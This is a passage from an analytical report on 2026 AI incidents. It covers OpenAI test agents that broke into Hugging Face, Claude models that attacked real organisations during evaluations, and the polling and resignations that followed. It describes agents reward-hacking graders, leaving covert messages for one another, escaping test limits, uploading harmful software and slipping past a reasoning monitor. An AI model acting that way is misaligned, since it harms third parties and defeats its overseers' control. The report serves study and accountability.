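| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to agents taking the test and decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
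| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI staff to investigate the agents again |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
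| 28–29 July | Engagious holds its first round of focus groups |
| 13 and 20 August | Engagious holds its second round |

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose. It had already reported the attack to the police, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The agents had copied some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

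### What OpenAI could explain afterwards

OpenAI could explain very little in the first days. Executives at other companies were demanding more detail, according to Fortune (2026), and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

The technical report gives a fairly full explanation. Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to each other. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents that could not finish a task kept going, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the limits of the test. Some left notes for other agents on an internal system meant for something else, and agents that found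 the notes joined in.

OpenAI's staff then reviewed millions of records of past training and testing, and found that cheating of this kind had become more common during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, so the training procedure adjusted its weights to make such behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. Clark and Amodei described the same fault in a boat-racing game in 2016, and OpenAI's report links to their work.

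The staff did not need to see inside the models. They read the reasoning that the models had written out as they worked, and counted what the models had done. When agents tried to trick the automated graders, they usually wrote openly that they were doing so. Nobody can say which of the prototype's weights led it to Hugging Face, but OpenAI could explain the incident reasonably well without knowing. The company had failed to foresee it, so the incident is mainly a case of unpredictability.

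Opacity may have contributed. With the kind of brain scan Amodei wants, developers might have noticed a disposition to cheat before the test began. But OpenAI could have noticed it more easily by reading text that was available to anyone on its staff.

Even calling the break-in at Hugging Face "unpredictable" is a little generous to OpenAI. Nobody predicted it, but staff had seen agents getting around the test's limits almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Staff let the test continue in June, and in July they blocked the agents' route and restarted the test two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents then found another way to leave each other messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't appreciate the significance of the messages, and that some early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

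Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German broadcaster's media lab, thought the companies were blaming the model. He told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, that "going rogue" was a way to avoid saying "we messed up with our experiment". OpenAI's statement of 21 July didn't use the phrase "going rogue", though. The phrase appeared in news coverage such as Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. That report also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the break-in "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Klingebiel's criticism applies better to the statement's description of the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, which draws attention away from the people who set it up.

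OpenAI also let outside investigators examine the models' behaviour. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company and took no payment from it.

### What Claude "believed"

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the environment online.

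At first Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, since Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library that programmers around the world use. Researchers showed each piece of information the model had received during the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly done so only 1% of the time.

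The researchers also replayed part of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without the hints and 88% with them. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When the researchers told it that the system was on the public internet, it stopped using that route every time, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

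The model's opacity matters more here than in OpenAI's case. The model may have misread its situation, or it may have been making excuses for something it would have done anyway, and telling which requires knowing what was happening inside it. Anthropic's interpretability tools only "weakly suggested" that what the model wrote differed from its internal state. Reading the model's reasoning, which had worked well for OpenAI, was also less reliable. Anthropic tested a system that monitors models' reasoning and found that it would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

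Anthropic also couldn't find a single root cause in its training. Like OpenAI, it had failed to predict the behaviour. Its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added one, and says that other gaps probably remain.

### Two rounds of focus groups

Engagious invited conservative and liberal men and women to dial tests, in which people typically turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. Its script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to future catastrophes. It ended with six proposed rules, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

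In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI, had publicly warned about it. Engagious found this "fairly convincing" to liberals but not to conservatives. Participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

OpenAI had admitted its part in the break-in a week earlier, but details were still coming out. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the time of the first round, and OpenAI's executives described the agents' messages to each other in early August. For the second round, Engagious left out the three executives and used simple terms to describe the break-in. It reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and it horrified many of them. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering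 in July now seemed plausible.

The firm had expected people to take catastrophe seriously once the script had acknowledged their everyday worries, but this wasn't enough without a real example.

The break-in horrified participants even though a company that hosts AI models is remote from most people's lives. That seems to count against what Trippenbach and colleagues suggested, that extinction warnings do badly because people struggle with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. People may instead doubt that such things could happen, which is close to what many people who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement told Moss and Sleegers.

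It also fits Slovic's observation that people can take a small accident as a sign of worse to come. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, similarly called the incident a warning shot.

### Did the incident persuade where warnings had failed?

Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part. Focus groups usually have about ten members, so each round probably involved a few dozen people. Replacing a few of them could have changed the result. Participants also hear one another, so one person's horror can spread to the rest of the group.

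Engagious tested one script in July and the other in August, after two more weeks of news, rather than assigning people to them at random. The July script argued that AI makes people dumber, which did poorly because users didn't think this was true of them. The August script argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. If that made the everyday part of the script more persuasive, participants may have been readier to accept what came after it. The August script also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Engagious had learned in July what didn't work, so the August script would probably have done better even without the break-in.

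Engagious doesn't name a client. It calls its two scripts "pro-safety" and "opposition", and its main finding is that there is a compelling case for regulation, so the client was probably a group that wants AI regulated. Such a group has good reason to want accurate research on its own messages, but also has reason to publish only the encouraging parts. Engagious says the opposition script, which promised great gains in health, food production and the economy, contained "a wide variety of weak arguments", but the firm presumably wrote those arguments itself.

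The first script was also a narrow test of expert testimony, because it relied on the heads of companies that few Americans trust to make decisions about AI. Conservatives who rejected Altman's warning might have listened to a scientist with no financial stake in AI. Expert opinion also came last in the small AI Impacts survey, which cited researchers instead of executives, but that may be only because the survey quoted a low figure.

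The second script also relied on the word of AI companies, including Altman's. Participants heard a summary of what OpenAI and Hugging Face had said about the break-in, and saw no evidence of it themselves. The important difference may be that Altman's warning was a forecast, while the break-in story described something that had already happened and embarrassed the company telling it.

Some people suspected that OpenAI wasn't very embarrassed. Klingebiel argued that AI companies benefit when the public sees their products as powerful and almost alive. But Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved, which would be hard to explain if the affair had been a publicity stunt.

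The break-in probably helped, because participants reacted to that story in particular and Engagious hadn't expected to need it. How much it helped is unknown, but Engagious could have found out by giving half of the August participants the same new script with the executives' warnings in place of the break-in.

### Terminator and the other films

After hearing about the break-in, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks its script may have prompted this by mentioning Hollywood first. But people outside the focus groups made similar comparisons without prompting. A reader commented under Hugging Face's announcement that it was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's report to a "sci-fi novel".

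When Pew asked what technology comes to mind when people think of AI, few named robots or science fiction. People seem to think of films when they hear a particular story and need a comparison. The comparison can weaken a warning, because someone who thinks "that's just a film" has a reason to stop listening. Admitting the resemblance first removes some of that objection, and a real case can then answer the rest. Engagious tested both changes together, so it can't tell which mattered more.

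The films also suggest different causes from those in the real incidents. In *Terminator*, a military AI sets out to exterminate humanity, and in *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and other machines come to life and attack people. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic says its models never strayed from their assigned exercises. The closest match on the participants' list is probably *2001*, in which a spaceship's computer kills crew members while pursuing its mission. Someone who pictures *Terminator* may conclude that the danger is a machine that hates people, and overlook that a company ran a dangerous test in an insecure environment.

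Despite the comparison, people still blame companies, at least in Britain. In August YouGov asked Britons who bears the most responsibility when AI systems break into other organisations' computers during testing. More than half (56%) chose the company that built the AI, while 14% chose individual researchers and engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company that was broken into. Most also wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes (64%) and the government to regulate testing more strictly (61%). Only 24% favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

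### What the polls can show

YouGov described the incidents to its respondents, so its results don't show how many people already knew about them. Engagious provides the clearest evidence of awareness from those weeks: most of its participants hadn't heard of the break-in more than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If the same was true of the country, the incident can't have changed American opinion much by mid-August, however strongly it affected people who heard about it.

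National polls are a poor guide to the incident's effect, mainly because of when they were taken. Pew asked its long-running question in June, a month too early. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people between 16 June and 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. The centre repeats some of its questions, so this survey could serve as a baseline for a later one.

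Since March, Reuters and Ipsos have asked whether AI is having a negative effect on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% said so in August and 39% in September. The September poll included about 1,300 people, so the three-point rise could be due to chance, and Americans had also heard other alarming news about AI by then.

An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos may reflect the summer's events. In it, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer, 65%, saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, though job loss usually ranks first when pollsters read out a list. The poll has no earlier figure for hacking, and people have worried about hackers for decades, so the break-ins may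 not be the reason. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Many Americans therefore see a high risk of AI hacking but not of extinction, although Engagious had used AI break-ins to make extinction seem more plausible.

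## An Anthropic researcher resigns, and the polls that followed, September 2026

In mid-August 2026, most people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views, and some of his colleagues said he was right. In mid-September, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. Because Coxon's warning was about loss of control and came soon after a real accident, the September polls are a good place to look for any quick effect of expert testimony on public opinion.

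### The petition, the resignation and the replies

In late July, soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter. They included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The signatories asked the US government to support international tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Automated AI development is AI research that AI systems do themselves. The signatories wanted companies to have a way to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

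Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his departure in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic did understand this, but thought no rival would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence first. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to limit their pace, and thought "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made this easier. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

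Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up he wrote that current models pose a "low" risk, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

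Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This supports Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. But Marks's statement is one employee's impression, and senior staff may be more worried partly because people who feared AI were more eager to join Anthropic in its early days.

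By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an essay on a technology blog. Jan Leike's similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 got 6 million. The blogger thinks the difference came from the replies, because colleagues of earlier leavers had mostly kept quiet, but that can't be the whole explanation. Hubinger's first reply had about 10 million views when the BBC reported on it, so most people who saw Coxon's post on X probably didn't see the reply there, although news reports carried both. The Wall Street Journal had also published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and the summer's break-ins had made the subject topical. View counts overstate the audience because X can count the same person more than once.

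### How much of the warning was about opacity

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report, prints the full text of Coxon's seven posts. Six are about the power of AI, the danger, the race and how to end it. He mentioned opacity only in the last post, where he asked researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to start a superintelligent "RL run" and to do so "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", according to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs and not others. He was speaking to colleagues who already knew that they lacked this understanding, and he gave that lack as a reason to refuse.

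The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon also told Axios that models now recognise when people are testing them and take this into account, and that they are becoming harder to monitor. He gave this and competition as his reasons for leaving. The table sorts what he and three others said that week. One of them is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit.

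| Speaker | Opacity | Racing | No adequate plan or method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon, on X | Researchers don't rigorously understand a model's "mind" | Both companies are racing to superintelligence | – |
| Coxon, to Axios | Models are becoming harder to monitor | Pressure could lead teams to skip steps in oversight | – |
| Hubinger | – | – | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
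| Marks | – | Companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals | Developers can only "nudge" models towards better behaviour |
| Christiano | – | – | The industry is not on track to make the risk acceptable |

Opacity makes alignment harder, which partly explains the missing plan. But the complaint about racing would stand even if researchers could read every model's aims, because it is about people's decisions. Americans were already telling pollsters something very similar, that AI was moving too fast and that they didn't trust the companies. If Coxon's posts did raise unease, opacity was probably not the main reason.

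Some evidence supported the claim about racing. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. But Nolan also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated the summer's incidents. Coxon's complaint was about where the competition was leading. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals.

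### What "more than 10%" means

Hubinger's estimate was a personal judgement, not based on any experiment. It covered the next ten years, while Coxon wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", about four years away. The blogger confused the two periods and wrote that Hubinger's figure was for "this decade". The Straits Times gave the right period but left out Hubinger's statement that current models pose a low risk.

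Nolan points out that Hubinger's figure is close to the answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But those questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's claim is considerably bolder.

"More than 10%" may not have sounded bold to members of the public who ignored the time limit, since the Americans AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave an average of 24%. The news for them was that the estimate came from the employee responsible for preventing the disaster, and that he had no plan for doing so.

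In a published assessment in August, Anthropic had said there was a low risk of its models becoming misaligned and exploiting a powerful organisation's systems. It gave a similar rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that does its own research. International Business Times reports that Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. This is consistent with Hubinger's follow-up, since he too thought the present risk was low and feared what would come next.

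### Company leaders agree, and the president does not

Anthropic first responded publicly by repeating that its models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Then, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

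Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report. But he proposed less than Coxon, who thought a temporary ban might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger concludes that Amodei's agreement with Coxon about the danger "cost nothing and changed nothing", and that the two men disagreed about who should be in charge.

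That seems right about the cost, but it seems too early to judge the effect. A joint slowdown requires rivals to want one, and within days two of Anthropic's main rivals had said publicly that they did. Antitrust law was a practical obstacle, because companies that agree to slow down together may appear to be colluding.

Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety. Nolan had reported several days earlier that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards the following year, so the announcement is weak evidence that the company gave anything up.

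Christiano had only just joined OpenAI's board, so he had less reason to defend the industry's record. According to Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". OpenAI referred Ghaffary to an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that the industry might need to coordinate a slowdown.

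The Los Angeles Times reported that President Donald Trump opposed slowing AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage. He called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. After meeting technology executives at the White House that month, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

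Members of Congress from both parties were more receptive. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on AI, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the situation an emergency. But the House was in recess until November, so it could not pass legislation quickly.

### Was it marketing?

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC she was "shocked" and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic hoped to do so as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Hall's suspicion resembles David Sacks's 2025 accusation of fear-mongering, but Sacks thought Anthropic wanted favourable regulation, while Hall was thinking of investors.

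Coxon had anticipated this. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives were more likely to tone down their fears for the press. His finances support his denial. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if the slowdown he wants happened. His timing with the Wall Street Journal shows that he wanted publicity, but most people who resign to warn the public would too.

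His short stay matters more because it limited what he could know about Anthropic. He spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so his account of Anthropic's thinking depends heavily on Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there and confirmed much of it. Their statements are also hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic presents itself as the company most careful about safety, and an admission that it has no plan for the most dangerous systems undermines that image. Hall later pleaded with investors not to put money into the company if those were its values.

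Anthropic may still benefit, since such warnings also advertise how powerful its products are. But the resignation is better evidence of motive than the founders' essays, because Coxon gave up money and described what people say in private, though he named nobody and published no messages.

In a poll for Politico that month, only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning of the danger as a marketing stunt. Some of the rest may have been unsure, so the result doesn't establish Landymore's inference that people by and large believe the leaders. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can distrust these leaders and still believe their warnings, because it doesn't take much trust to believe a company that says its own product is dangerous.

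### What pollsters asked in September and October

Several polling organisations questioned Americans within two weeks of the resignation.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Adults | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% see a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Pessimism about AI outweighs optimism, and people who expect it to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways too |
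| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 39% see a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, and 73% worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | – | 38% are very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Published October | – | 57% think AI is bad for society |

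Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) and Landymore both reported from the Politico poll that a majority of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, and Landymore's headline called them "terrified". The figure is 63% if it includes people who chose "moderate risk" and 37% if it doesn't. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, and the poll had no earlier results to support the word "now" in the headline.

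Quinnipiac's 73% needs similar care. Quinnipiac asked whether systems that don't exist yet "could potentially" threaten survival, and almost half of those who were concerned were only "somewhat" concerned. Like CBS, it found that people fear other people more than machines. After a summer of break-ins by AI agents and a week of warnings about extinction, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents causing harm.

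Politico's poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. An average of 12% across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The American figure was 17%, so the other five countries must have averaged about 11%. Support for pausing development varied much less between countries, from 45% to 51%.

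### Did opinion change?

All but one of the results in that table are single readings, which can't show the effect of a resignation. Three pollsters had earlier figures for the same question.

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
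| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (YouGov), liberals | 42% in 2023 | 61% |
| The same, conservatives | 45% in 2023 | 44% |

The Reuters/Ipsos series has the best timing, with one poll in the month before the resignation and one less than two weeks after it. To judge whether three points is a real change, suppose the August poll also had 1,277 respondents. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one pair of polls to another, is

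√(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, either side of the three-point rise, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 4,446 adults in August 2025, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*. With that many people in August 2026, the range would run from about zero to six, which would still not clearly show a rise. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which usually widens the range further.

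The 39% was the highest figure since the series began in March, but a poll series will sometimes reach a new high by chance even when opinion hasn't changed. If 69% of adults had followed the news about a slowdown, a seven-point rise, the upper end of the range, would mean that about one in ten of them had switched to a negative view. The poll is consistent with an effect that large and with no effect.

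Quinnipiac's result makes a large shift less likely. Its March poll had 1,397 respondents, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. If the September poll had a similar number, the 95% range for the change would be from a six-point fall to a two-point rise. The Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation both happened in those six months. The big increase came earlier, since only 44% had expected more harm than good in 2025. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to harm their daily life.

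YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals over three years and hardly changed among conservatives. ChatGPT spread and many warnings were issued in that time, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to September's events. Conservatives lived through the same progress and the same break-ins, which suggests that the messenger or the politics matters. Trump's dismissal of the warnings could be part of the reason, but Engagious had already found in July that conservatives were unmoved when company leaders warned of catastrophe.

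YouGov reported that Americans' concerns about AI were "rising quickly", based on a poll with The Economist on 18–21 September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). It drew a similar conclusion about Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Worry about AI as a danger may therefore have risen while judgements about its overall effect barely changed. The executives' appeals and Trump's reaction also came in September, so the polls can't show how much Coxon contributed to any rise.

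The 39% in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll and the 57% in October's poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos are not comparable, because half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. In the ABC poll, 42% said AI was good for society. If opinion was about the same in both months, most of the undecided people leaned towards "good" once they had to choose. In October, 50% also said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, so many people think it is worse for society than for themselves.

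### Stop, slow down or carry on

People's answers about what companies should do depended on the options each poll offered. Politico asked whether to pause the development of more powerful AI or continue because of the benefits, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. Reuters and Ipsos asked only about slowing down, which 55% thought would be good and 13% bad. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

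A pause is therefore popular mainly when the alternative is continuing as before. When people can also choose a slowdown, many who might have supported Coxon's temporary ban move closer to Amodei's position. They don't necessarily trust Amodei to carry out a slowdown, since 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted the government or some other authority to require independent safety standards, even if this delayed development.

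CBS found that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% chose safe and responsible development over staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% chose staying ahead. Many people evidently want both and disagree only when a poll makes them choose. Politico's poll found a sharper division by party. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, while Trump's voters split 44% to 40%.

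Support for a slowdown also doesn't mean that voters will insist on one. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), published nine days after Coxon's resignation, reports that the share of Americans who named AI as a policy priority had more than doubled since December, but only to 16%, far below the shares who named the cost of living or jobs.
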